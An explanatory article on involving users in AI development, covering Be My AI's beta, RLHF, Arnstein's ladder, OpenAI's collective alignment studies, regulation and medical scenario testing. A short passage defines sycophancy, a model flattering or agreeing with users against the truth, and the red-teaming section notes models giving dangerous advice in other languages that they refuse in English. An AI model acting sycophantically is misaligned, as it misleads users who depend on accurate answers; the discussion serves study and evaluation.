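# Involving diverse users in AI development, and what their feedback can show about safety

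## What does it mean to involve users in AI development?

Involving users in AI development means including the people who use an AI system, or who are affected by it, in designing, training, testing and running it. Their contributions range from a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer to a vote on whether anyone should build the system. Researchers call a contribution "participatory input" when the developer collects it so that it can influence the system. Companies, governments and academics have recommended involving users for years, but they agree much less on how much power it should give people.

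### One product, stage by stage

Be My AI is a feature of Be My Eyes, a phone app that has connected blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers since 2015. The user photographs a letter or a shelf, and an AI model describes the picture and answers questions about it. At launch in 2023, the model was GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images.

Whoever chooses the problem, before any code is written, decides much of what follows. Blind people might most want photo descriptions, or they might prefer help finding a bus stop. In *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023), Be My Eyes wrote that its team had begun working with the blind community to build AI into the existing platform. That suggests the company already had a solution in mind when it involved the community.

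Data collection is the next stage where users can be involved. A model learns to describe pictures from examples, and photographs by sighted people include few of the blurred, badly lit shots that blind people often take. Be My Eyes complained publicly in 2024 that AI developers were leaving blind people out. Be My Eyes (2026) announced in February that it would supply video from its platform to Meta for training. Users can opt out and still have full use of the app.

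Be My AI's testers began using GPT-4V after its main training had ended. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a document on the model's risks and tests, reports that training finished in 2022 and outside access began in March 2023. OpenAI shaped the model with the preferences of other people, whom it calls human trainers.

Blind users had a much larger role in testing. Nearly 200 of them tried the product from March to early August 2023, and by September the group had grown to 16,000 people requesting 25,000 descriptions a day. They found that the model confidently made basic errors. One tester heard about an item that was not on the menu. Errors like this, which have no basis in the picture, are called hallucinations.

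The release raised a dispute about privacy that counting errors could not settle. Testers wanted descriptions of faces, including their own, but OpenAI's software sometimes blurred faces or left them out for privacy reasons. Be My Eyes told its users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) that it shared their frustration. OpenAI then began designing safeguards that would let the app describe a face without naming the person. The complaints seem to have influenced the policy, though OpenAI still decided it. Be My Eyes also warned users against relying on the app for prescriptions, allergens or crossing the street.

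Monitoring starts at release and has no fixed end. At 25,000 descriptions a day, a fault that affects one description in 100,000 turns up about every four days, but a small pilot could easily miss it. Users also ask for changes after they have used a product for a while. The app's Winter 2025 update added automatic reading aloud, which low-vision users had requested, according to Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Winter Update Brings New Features*.

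### Users, raters and affected non-users

The argument over faces involved people who had never opened the app. An affected non-user is someone whom a system affects but who does not operate it, such as a person in the background of a photograph. A welfare applicant scored by an algorithm is also an affected non-user, with more at stake, while the official who reads the score is the user. In its planning worksheet *Define the purpose*, Microsoft asks developers separately who will interact with a technology and who will feel its impact. This separation is useful because the two groups' interests can conflict. Blind users, for example, wanted more facial detail, while the people in their photographs had reason to want less.

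People affected by an AI system who don't use it are also harder to reach, because they have no account or feedback button. Be My Eyes lets anyone using its services opt out of AI training, but that option isn't open to a passer-by who appears in a user's video. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of adequate ways for the communities most affected by AI harms to take part as one of the field's significant gaps.

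Raters are people whom a developer pays or recruits to judge a model's answers. They are imperfect stand-ins for users because they know different things. When a blind user asks a model to describe a photograph of a shirt, a sighted rater can spot a wrong colour in the description but does not know whether the shirt is for a funeral. That information has to come from the user, who cannot check the colour.

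### Feedback and how it reaches a model

User feedback is what users tell a system's developer about it, either deliberately or through their behaviour. Deliberate feedback, such as a thumbs-down, a comment or a complaint, is called explicit feedback. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed 11 blind participants several ways of steering Be My AI, including answering it with "Helpful" or "Not helpful". They had to warn the participants that the app would not keep their preferences, so users could give feedback without it having a lasting effect.

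Implicit feedback is behaviour that a developer reads as feedback, such as continuing a conversation or returning the next day. OpenAI sampled what early GPT-4V testers had typed in July and August 2023 and found requests about diagnoses, treatments and medication, without anyone having to file a report. But behaviour is easy to misread, because a user who asks five follow-up questions may be fascinated or may be struggling to get a plain answer. One participant in a diary study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), wrote, "It just feels like pulling teeth to get all of the information!"

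Developers compare two versions of a product with A/B tests, which assign users to a version at random and measure what they do. The developer of a photo app might give half its users one-sentence descriptions and the other half full paragraphs, then count how many in each half return the next day. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the version. But this test only measures whether people return, and people also return to products that serve them badly.

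A use-case scenario describes a particular person doing a particular task with the system in a particular setting. For example, a blind traveller alone in a dim hotel room photographs two similar pill bottles and asks which one is the painkiller. A feature description such as "reads medicine labels" would leave out the poor light, the curved label and the absence of anyone to check the answer. The curve alone can make a label much harder for a tool to read. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two reading tools read every word of printed material such as magazines but only 13 percent of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

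Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's judgments into training. In its common form, raters see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving every answer a score *r*. The gap between two scores stands for the probability that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

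Raters should therefore prefer a description with a score of 2 to one with a score of 1 about 73 percent of the time. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers earn high scores. If raters tend to prefer descriptions that mention colours, the reward model scores those descriptions higher and the original model learns to mention colours. Whether a description is true affects this training only to the extent that raters notice and care.

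People also like to hear that they are right, and a model can learn that too. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. For example, if a man holds up a carton of cow's milk and asks, "This is the oat milk, isn't it?", a sycophantic model agrees.

### From Scandinavian unions to Google's advice

The idea of designing computer systems with the people who will use them at work developed in Scandinavia. In the early 1970s the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with Norway's Iron and Metal Workers' Union, whose members wanted to understand, and bargain over, the systems their employers were installing. In the 1980s researchers in the UTOPIA project worked with Nordic graphic workers to design tools for laying out newspaper pages, using mock-ups that the workers could handle and change. This work grew into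 participatory design, which was political from the start because it aimed to give workers a say in decisions about their workplaces.

User-centred design, which spread through the software industry from the 1980s, involves users less than participatory design does. Designers study users to find out what they need and later bring them back to assess the result. According to Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, participatory design lets people without technical training contribute directly to the design and challenges designers' power over them, while user-centred design has become the usual process in industry.

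Google's advice to AI developers mostly follows the user-centred tradition. *Responsible AI practices* tells them to "Engage with a diverse set of users and use-case scenarios" and to incorporate feedback before and throughout a project. Google says this adds a wider variety of perspectives and increases the number of people who benefit. It also recommends testing on a small fraction of live traffic, surveying users, measuring error rates for separate subgroups and monitoring after launch. Its example is a speech recogniser trained on American adults, which may fail on teenagers' slang, some regional British accents and people who stutter.

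In January 2019, readers of a statistics blog criticized Google's guidance under the heading *Google on Responsible AI Practices* (2019). One commenter pointed out that simulated queries and friends in the next cubicle may not resemble the people who will actually use a product. Involving diverse users is supposed to solve this problem. Google's recommendation leaves the decisions with the developer, as does much of the official guidance that has followed.

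### Arnstein's ladder

How many people a developer asks doesn't determine how much say they get. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969) made this point about American city planning. It ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens had over the outcome. John Gaber, who studied the article's history, traces it to Arnstein's work as chief adviser on citizen participation in the federal Model Cities Program in 1967 and 1968.

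The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, are ways of managing people under the name of participation. At informing, officials tell people what is going to happen, often too late for them to change it. At consultation, officials ask for opinions without promising to act on them. At placation, people may advise, perhaps from a seat on a committee, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens start to gain power at partnership, where they can negotiate. They gain more through delegated power and then citizen control, where they hold most of the seats or run the programme outright.

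Be My Eyes' warning about prescriptions informs users, and the beta test mainly consulted them. Examples of users having more power are rarer. Google Research describes one, Project Elevate Black Voices, which collects speech recordings to improve speech technology. Google provides funding, while Howard University keeps the ownership and licensing of the dataset. This gives Howard real control over the dataset, but not over the products that other people make from it.

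Besides broken promises, Arnstein criticized consultation for asking people what they wanted without telling them their options. She wrote that survey after survey had found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds for their children. But most of the women had answered without knowing what else they could ask for, and had chosen something small because they thought they might get it. If they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible, they might have ranked the playgrounds lower. Choosing between two chatbot answers limits users in the same way, because they can say which answer is better but cannot say that the chatbot should not be handling the matter at all.

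Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory AI and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most projects consulted people about narrow implementation details and left the main design decisions to the researchers. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, draws on fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines to argue that even highly participatory projects often hand control back to the builders after launch.

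Arnstein called her ladder a simplification and noted that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. The ladder also measures only how much power participants have. A group with full control can still make a bad decision, and the tester who reported the phantom menu item gave useful feedback despite only being consulted.

### Why involve people, and what would count as success

One reason to involve users is that they know things developers do not. A person who stutters learns within minutes that a speech recogniser fails on stuttering, while its developers may never have thought to test for it. This reason applies only if users' input reveals something new.

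A second reason is that people have a right to a say in what affects them. Delgado and colleagues call this a normative motivation, as opposed to the instrumental one of getting a better outcome. It applies even if participation turns out not to improve the product. Hans Jørgen Wiberg, the founder of Be My Eyes, made a similar argument when he spoke of a "moral imperative" for AI models to account for blind people as they really are. If people have this right, it belongs at least as much to affected non-users, who cannot simply stop using the system.

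Involving users may also build trust. The essay on the OECD site argues that systems under community governance are more likely to win lasting trust and use, and that systems without it risk rejection. This reason is the most ambiguous, because trust is only good for people when the system deserves it. Developers can also collect opinions mainly to look legitimate, which critics call participation-washing.

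Evidence can test whether people's input improves the system and whether their approval shows that it is safe, and the two answers can differ. On the first question, OpenAI reported, without figures, that hallucinations and errors became less frequent and less severe during the Be My AI beta, and testers noticed that it read text better. This before-and-after comparison is at least the right kind of evidence, but it cannot separate the testers' contribution from everything else OpenAI changed in those months.

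A safety signal is an observation that makes it more or less likely that a system is causing or will cause harm. User approval does not always meet this definition. Suppose an AI system reads medicine labels aloud to blind users, who give a thumbs-up to 80 percent of its correct readings and 80 percent of its misreadings because they cannot tell which is which. A thumbs-up then does not change the odds that the system misread the label.

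In a diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 20 blind and low-vision people spent two weeks in late 2024 using a research app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and modelled on products like Be My AI. On average, they rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 and their trust at 3.76. The app's first descriptions of their photos were nearly always accurate, but 22.2 percent of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong, sometimes in ways that were hard to notice, such as giving a 100 mg dose as 200 mg. Participants gave a satisfaction rating of 1 or 2 in only 31 of the 446 completed diary entries, typically when they had some idea of the right answer. One man gave the lowest rating after the app misread his seat number on a plane and caused confusion during boarding.

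Participants rated whole interactions rather than single answers, so the study cannot show how many wrong answers pleased the people who got them. The researchers had also told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes, but that would not make users better at noticing the ones that remain.

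## How do developers gather input before release?

The cheapest way to involve users is to watch a few of them try the product, which takes some staff time and a small payment to each participant. In a usability test, a researcher gives someone a prototype and a task, notes where they get stuck, and often interviews them before or after. The product team then decides which problems to fix. Participants have little influence, because the team has already decided what the product is for by the time it has a prototype to test.

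For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Interviewees close to product teams said they regularly tested usability with small groups of potential users. One interviewee found that people gave much clearer feedback when discussing a particular product's goals.

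Rater panels work on a larger scale. The developer collects thousands of judgments about which answer is better, then trains the model on them with little further discussion. Most of the cost is the raters' pay. Together, raters can change how a model answers millions of people, but each rater has little influence and can choose only among the answers the developer shows them.

When raters can only choose among the answers a model gives them, a lot of disagreement can stay hidden. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that these answers are usually too similar to reveal how people's values differ. For example, if four answers about an ageing parent all recommend a care home, a rater who thinks children should take their parents in has no way to express that. The researchers instead prompted the model for answers that deliberately differ from one another, which made training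 much better at learning varied preferences. They also built Community Alignment, a dataset hosted by Meta that holds 233,319 comparisons by raters in five countries.

In an opt-in test release, such as the Be My AI beta, people bring their own tasks. They can therefore raise subjects the developer never thought to ask about, as the Be My AI testers did with blurred faces. The developer collects usage records and error reports, and its engineers and policy staff decide how to respond. It has to pay to support the testers and sort what they send in. Testing also burdens the testers, who are the first to run into the faults.

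Developers also recruit outsiders to look for failures, a practice called red teaming. Testers who speak other languages or come from other cultures can find failures that the developer's own staff would not recognise. For example, a Swahili speaker might get dangerous advice in Swahili that the model refuses to give in English, or a tester in India might spot a caste insult in an answer that looks harmless to an American. Testers send in the request, the answer and an explanation of the harm, which gives them some influence over what counts as a failure. The developer's safety staff decide whether to add training examples, add a filter or do nothing. This testing is expensive because every language needs its own testers and someone qualified to judge their reports.

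Public surveys on model behaviour can give people more influence because they cover the rules a model should follow as well as its answers. Anthropic tried this in its 2023 Collective Constitutional AI experiment, and OpenAI ran a larger international study in 2025. Respondents give opinions and reasons, which staff turn into rules. Surveying 1,000 people costs a large company little, but turning their responses into rules takes skilled work and leaves room for the company's own views.

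Participants have the most influence in co-design, where they help create the design instead of reacting to one. They might sketch screens, build mock-ups or propose limits on what the system does, then work with designers to turn these ideas into a plan. Delgado and colleagues describe a social robot project in which researchers interviewed participants, brainstormed designs with them and checked the final ideas with the community. Co-design needs trust and repeated meetings, which are hard to fit into a university semester or a product deadline. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues about setting up a multi-year project in the hope that outside funding would arrive later. If the money does not come, the project may end before the participants benefit.

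### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. It trains and tests models against this document, so a change to the Spec can eventually affect everyone who uses ChatGPT. In February 2025, OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had already led to some changes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a more formal study.

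OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. All had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

OpenAI gave each participant 5 to 20 invented requests on subjects where people disagree about the right answer, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Each request came with four possible answers. OpenAI generated three to represent different opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants, who did not have to read the Spec, ranked the four answers and explained their ranking. They also scored some ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write their own.

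To find out which answers best fit its own rules, OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same four answers. OpenAI calls this setup the Model Spec Ranker. On average, people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time, and especially often on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

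The 80 percent agreement is weaker evidence of public approval of OpenAI's rules than it may seem. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would reach 50 percent. More importantly, GPT-5 Thinking had been trained on data about human preferences before it was given the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably affected how the model interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI could have checked this by having the model rank the answers without the Spec and measuring how far agreement fell.

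OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations, drafted new wording, and kept the drafts that brought the Model Spec Ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI ran this both on large batches of conversations and on one conversation at a time, and the two sets of proposals overlapped a lot. In the other, a researcher reviewed the responses and wrote the proposals. A model then judged whether the participants' explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or were unrelated to it.

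The researcher noticed things that the automated process missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to take account of indirect suicidal intent. But the automated process could process explanations from a million participants, which is more than a researcher could read. OpenAI recognised that people may not accept a process as legitimate if it has many automated steps that they find hard to interpret. It did not ask participants whether they agreed with the final proposals, so it may have misread what they wanted.

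The proposals then went to internal review. Staff weighed them against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the survey could not reveal. They were less likely to change a rule with high authority in the Spec, where some rules override others. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can normally propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. The company says that public feedback has led to many changes since 2024, but its employees still decide what to change.

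One of the changes OpenAI adopted mostly clarified the Spec's existing rule on political persuasion. *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, compares the old and new wording. The old wording already allowed general persuasive political content, as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new wording refers to content for an unspecified or broad audience and adds that the topic, politician or party makes no difference.

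Many participants wanted OpenAI to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because this could enable individually targeted persuasion on a large scale. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a 41-year-old father of two who asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model may give him relevant information and general arguments for the other side, but it may not tailor the persuasion to him. Otherwise, anyone could get tailored persuasion by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Someone ranking answers to that one request would see only a man asking for help, so OpenAI had good reason to consider more than the rankings.

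A large share of participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI deferred that change until it had done more research and product work, according to *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), from the AI news site LLMBase. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company delayed it twice and shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica, reported that the feature still had no launch date.

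The survey could not have settled this question because, as OpenAI admits, participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. They might have kept the same view after hearing those objections, but the researchers did not present them.

### The 2026 follow-up

A ranking shows which answer someone prefers but not why. In January 2026 OpenAI released criteria that participants had written and rated from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (the model should do this). *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains how the researchers turned these criteria into a way of scoring models. After they removed unclear and irrelevant entries, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 requests.

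One request came from a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the model to warn the manager about legal penalties and not repeat the stereotype. The criteria also included a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that did not scold the manager, and the full dataset keeps such conflicts.

The researchers also made a shorter version with at most four highly rated criteria per request. They tried to make these criteria compatible but did not always succeed. For example, for a parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one criterion is to avoid expressing personal opinions, and another is to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The researchers warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

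To score an answer on the full dataset, they add up the weights of the criteria it satisfies and divide by the highest total possible. The weight of a criterion is:

weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The fourth root keeps widely rated criteria from dominating the rest, but it also gives a single participant a lot of weight. Participants did not see the criteria others wrote, so each participant-written criterion has only one rating. If its author rates it 10, its weight is 10 × 1 = 10. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average also has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10.

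Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the requests with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Each person ranked three answers to a request: the original favourite, one that a model had rewritten to satisfy more of the criteria, and one that it had rewritten to be more helpful and clear in general. The answer with the higher score won a little over 60 percent of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the scores matched the combined order for about 75 percent of pairs. The second figure is probably higher because averaging cancels out some individual disagreement. The criteria therefore contain information about what people want, but they are a weak guide to what any one person wants.

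Specific criteria are more useful than simple preferences for finding out how two models differ. In one test, two GPT-5 models refused to help a user adopt a child from Guatemala using forged documents and bribery. Only GPT-5 Thinking met the criteria of explaining that this was illegal, describing the penalties, and recommending experts in Guatemalan adoption law. A simple preference for its answer would not have shown whether people liked those details or just the answer's length.

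All five models compared, from the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 generations, scored well above 50 percent. An internal version that complies more often with potentially harmful requests scored lowest. This suggests the criteria reward some caution, but the researchers warn that a higher score is not always better and that a low score does not by itself indicate a safety problem.

### How much say participants get

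OpenAI published unusually full details of its study, but it divided the work in a common way, with the public giving opinions and the developer making the decisions. In the 80 participatory AI projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed in 2023, participants rarely did more than give opinions.

| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
| --- | --- |
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
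| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

The zero partly reflects how the researchers chose the projects, since a group that rejected AI would not have produced an AI project to review. The other low figures are harder to explain this way. A person who helps word a system's explanations may still have no say over which mistakes it makes. For example, lowering the decision threshold in a fraud detector catches more fraud but also flags more innocent people. Only eight projects let participants give input on such choices.

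The people Delgado and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time and money. One said that senior management set the targets, so getting users' interests included meant fighting with them. Some projects used stand-ins for people they could not involve, including other people who spoke on their behalf and algorithms that simulated them.

Groves and colleagues heard similar complaints at commercial labs. Nobody was clearly responsible for involving the public, and companies did not reward staff who did this work. One interviewee wanted to do more participatory work but thought that making language models truthful would take priority. Many interviewees also worried about exploiting participants, particularly people from marginalised groups whose advice a company might use mainly for marketing. One recalled being told to "go back and get a different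 answer" from participants.

The researchers concluded that participation had little lasting effect on these companies and gave the public no decision-making power in them. Twelve interviews cannot represent an industry, and three interviewees did not allow the researchers to quote them. But most interviewees already knew about public participation, and even they could describe few examples from their own companies, so such examples were probably rare.

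OpenAI's 2025 study is consistent with these earlier findings about power but differs in two respects. Groves and colleagues' interviewees saw little incentive for companies to publish participatory work, partly because competitors might learn from it, but OpenAI released its data and explained why it had turned down popular proposals. The interviewees had also met a problem with general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. One recalled a public discussion of AI's benefits and harms that was too unfocused to be useful to the company. OpenAI avoided this by asking people about specific requests, although this meant participants could not choose the subjects themselves.

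### Official guidance and law

In the United States, the main official guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. NIST released it in January 2023 for voluntary use (Winters and Fergusson, 2023, *Framing the Risk Management Framework*). Organisations can choose which of its recommendations to apply.

NIST recommends that, before release, developers document the types of people who will use a system, what they expect from it and how it might affect individuals and communities. Developers could do this without speaking to any users. NIST also recommends that users and affected communities have a way to report problems and appeal against a system's decisions, and that developers include this feedback in their evaluations. myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.3* reproduces this recommendation and the reason for it, which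 is that the people who build and run a system may not see many of its effects. In its accompanying advice, NIST tells organisations to act on the feedback and share it.

The right to appeal is especially valuable to people who are affected by a system but don't use it, because they have no feedback button. If a system wrongly scores a welfare applicant, the applicant could get the money back through an appeal.

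The European Union's AI Act is binding. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. They have no general duty to consult users before release, though the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct that involve stakeholders in design.

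The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. One requires providers to monitor how their systems perform after release. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027 or later.

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can use to meet their duties under the Act. The code is voluntary, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter, and companies may comply by other means. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined.

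Companies that sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commit to analysing each serious risk and deciding whether it is acceptable before they release a model. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the steps, which include testing the model, gathering "model-independent information" from sources other than those tests, and monitoring after release. The code lists public surveys and community consultations among the ways to gather this information, alongside literature reviews and expert interviews. Its suggestions for monitoring after release include collecting users' feedback, opening anonymous reporting channels and talking regularly with affected people. A company can choose among these methods, so it could follow the code before release by consulting experts and reading research, without asking any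 users.

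## What do realistic use-case scenarios reveal that other tests miss?

Realistic use-case scenarios can reveal that people are unable to get the answer they need from an AI system, or to act on it, even when the system answers exam questions correctly. The most thorough evidence of this comes from medicine.

### Building a set of scenarios

Developers can build a set of scenarios by listing kinds of user, tasks and settings, then combining one item from each list. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, the users might include a pharmacist, a worried parent and a person reading in a second language. They might want to check a dose, find out whether two medicines are safe together, or work out what to do after a mistake. They might be at a pharmacy counter, at home at two in the morning, or on a bus with a weak phone signal. Three lists of three give 27 combinations, and three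 lists of ten give 1,000, so developers have to choose which ones to use.

The developer can drop combinations that make no sense. In *CoReflect* (2026), a method for testing chatbots, the researchers write user profiles and scenarios separately, pair them, and keep only the plausible pairs. The developer can then rate the remaining scenarios by how likely they are and how much harm a bad answer could do. The ratings here are invented and use a scale from 1 to 5.

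| Scenario | Likelihood | Severity | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A parent at home asks whether a syrup comes without sugar | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| A pharmacist at the counter checks a dose for a patient with kidney disease | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| A Spanish speaker on a bus asks how to take tablets labelled "once daily" | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| A parent at 2 a.m. has given a child two products that both contain paracetamol | 1 | 5 | 5 |

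The Spanish speaker is included because "once" means eleven in Spanish. Multiplying the ratings ranks a question about sugar level alongside a possible overdose, so a sensible developer would also keep every scenario with the highest severity, however rare.

Usage records can replace some of the guesswork about how likely a scenario is. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker, between January and August 2025. The records include users' ages, symptoms and the time of day, which would help a developer decide how many scenarios should involve, say, an older man with chest pain at night. They don't include people who gave up before the end.

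For each scenario, the developer also needs to write down what the person knows, what they will probably leave out, and what would count as a good outcome. The pharmacist will give the patient's weight and kidney function without prompting, but the parent may type only that her daughter has had her fever syrup and some cold medicine. A good answer has to include questions about how much the child took, when, and how old she is. An exam question that supplies these details leaves out the step most likely to go wrong, which is getting them from the user.

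*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for what tests miss when they begin with a case that someone has already put into words. Doctors close this gap by asking about the patient's history. In an older study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

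Testing several versions of each scenario can also show which details change an answer. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used this method to test the health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They made 16 versions of each of 60 short cases written by clinicians, which gave them 960 answers to score. The versions varied details such as the patient's race and gender, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. In 52 percent of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

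The format of the test may have caused some of those failures. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) criticizes the researchers for making the chatbot choose A, B, C or D and telling it not to ask questions. In a trial of five leading models on 17 cases, accuracy rose by 6.4 points when the messages read like a patient's own. That trial is too small and too different from the original test to show how much of the 52 percent came from the format. But a chatbot that isn't allowed to ask questions cannot help the parent with the two medicines, even if her case is realistic.

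### The Oxford study of medical advice

Unlike those two tests, a study by Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford had members of the public use the LLMs themselves. It was published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). The 2025 preprint had a blunter title, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.

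Three doctors wrote ten cases and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions each case might involve. In one case, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, gave each one or two cases, and told them to imagine they were the patient. They randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers between August and October 2024.

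Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. They also gave the cases directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, with the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
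| GPT-4o as the patient, using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their own methods | more often than people using a model | no significant difference from people using a model |

People using the models did worse at naming relevant conditions than the control group, who had a search engine, even though the models contained almost all the knowledge the task required. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, but still did so in less than half of their answers. Random guessing would have picked the right level of care 20 percent of the time. The models alone did not do very well on that question either, so they account for some of the failure there.

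In the transcripts of conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 95 percent when they had the full text. Participants often left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in only seven of those did the person add more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones case never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

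More information was lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. Participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestion, since 38.7 percent of the conditions they listed were correct.

Small differences in wording mattered too. Two people given the headache case told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain that a doctor would have asked about.

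Participants' opinions did little to reveal these problems. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had been no better at choosing the level of care and worse at identifying the conditions. The other two models had no such effect on recommendations.

The participants were not ill, and a frightened person might describe symptoms more or less carefully. The cases covered common conditions, for which a search engine works well. All three models are now old, and current ones may be better at asking questions. Only another trial with people could establish that, and many newer tests still don't involve people. For example, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, November 2026)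 compared three recent models on patients' questions about breathing problems by scoring only the models' answers.

### Why cheaper tests did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether a developer could have predicted their result without recruiting participants. They scored the models on 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80 percent on the questions while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

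The simulated patients' accuracy was a poor predictor of people's accuracy, although they had looked more promising because they held whole conversations. For the level of care, a 10-point rise in the simulated patients' accuracy went with a rise of only 2 to 3 points in people's, with wide margins of error. Perfect prediction would have meant a 10-point rise. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two.

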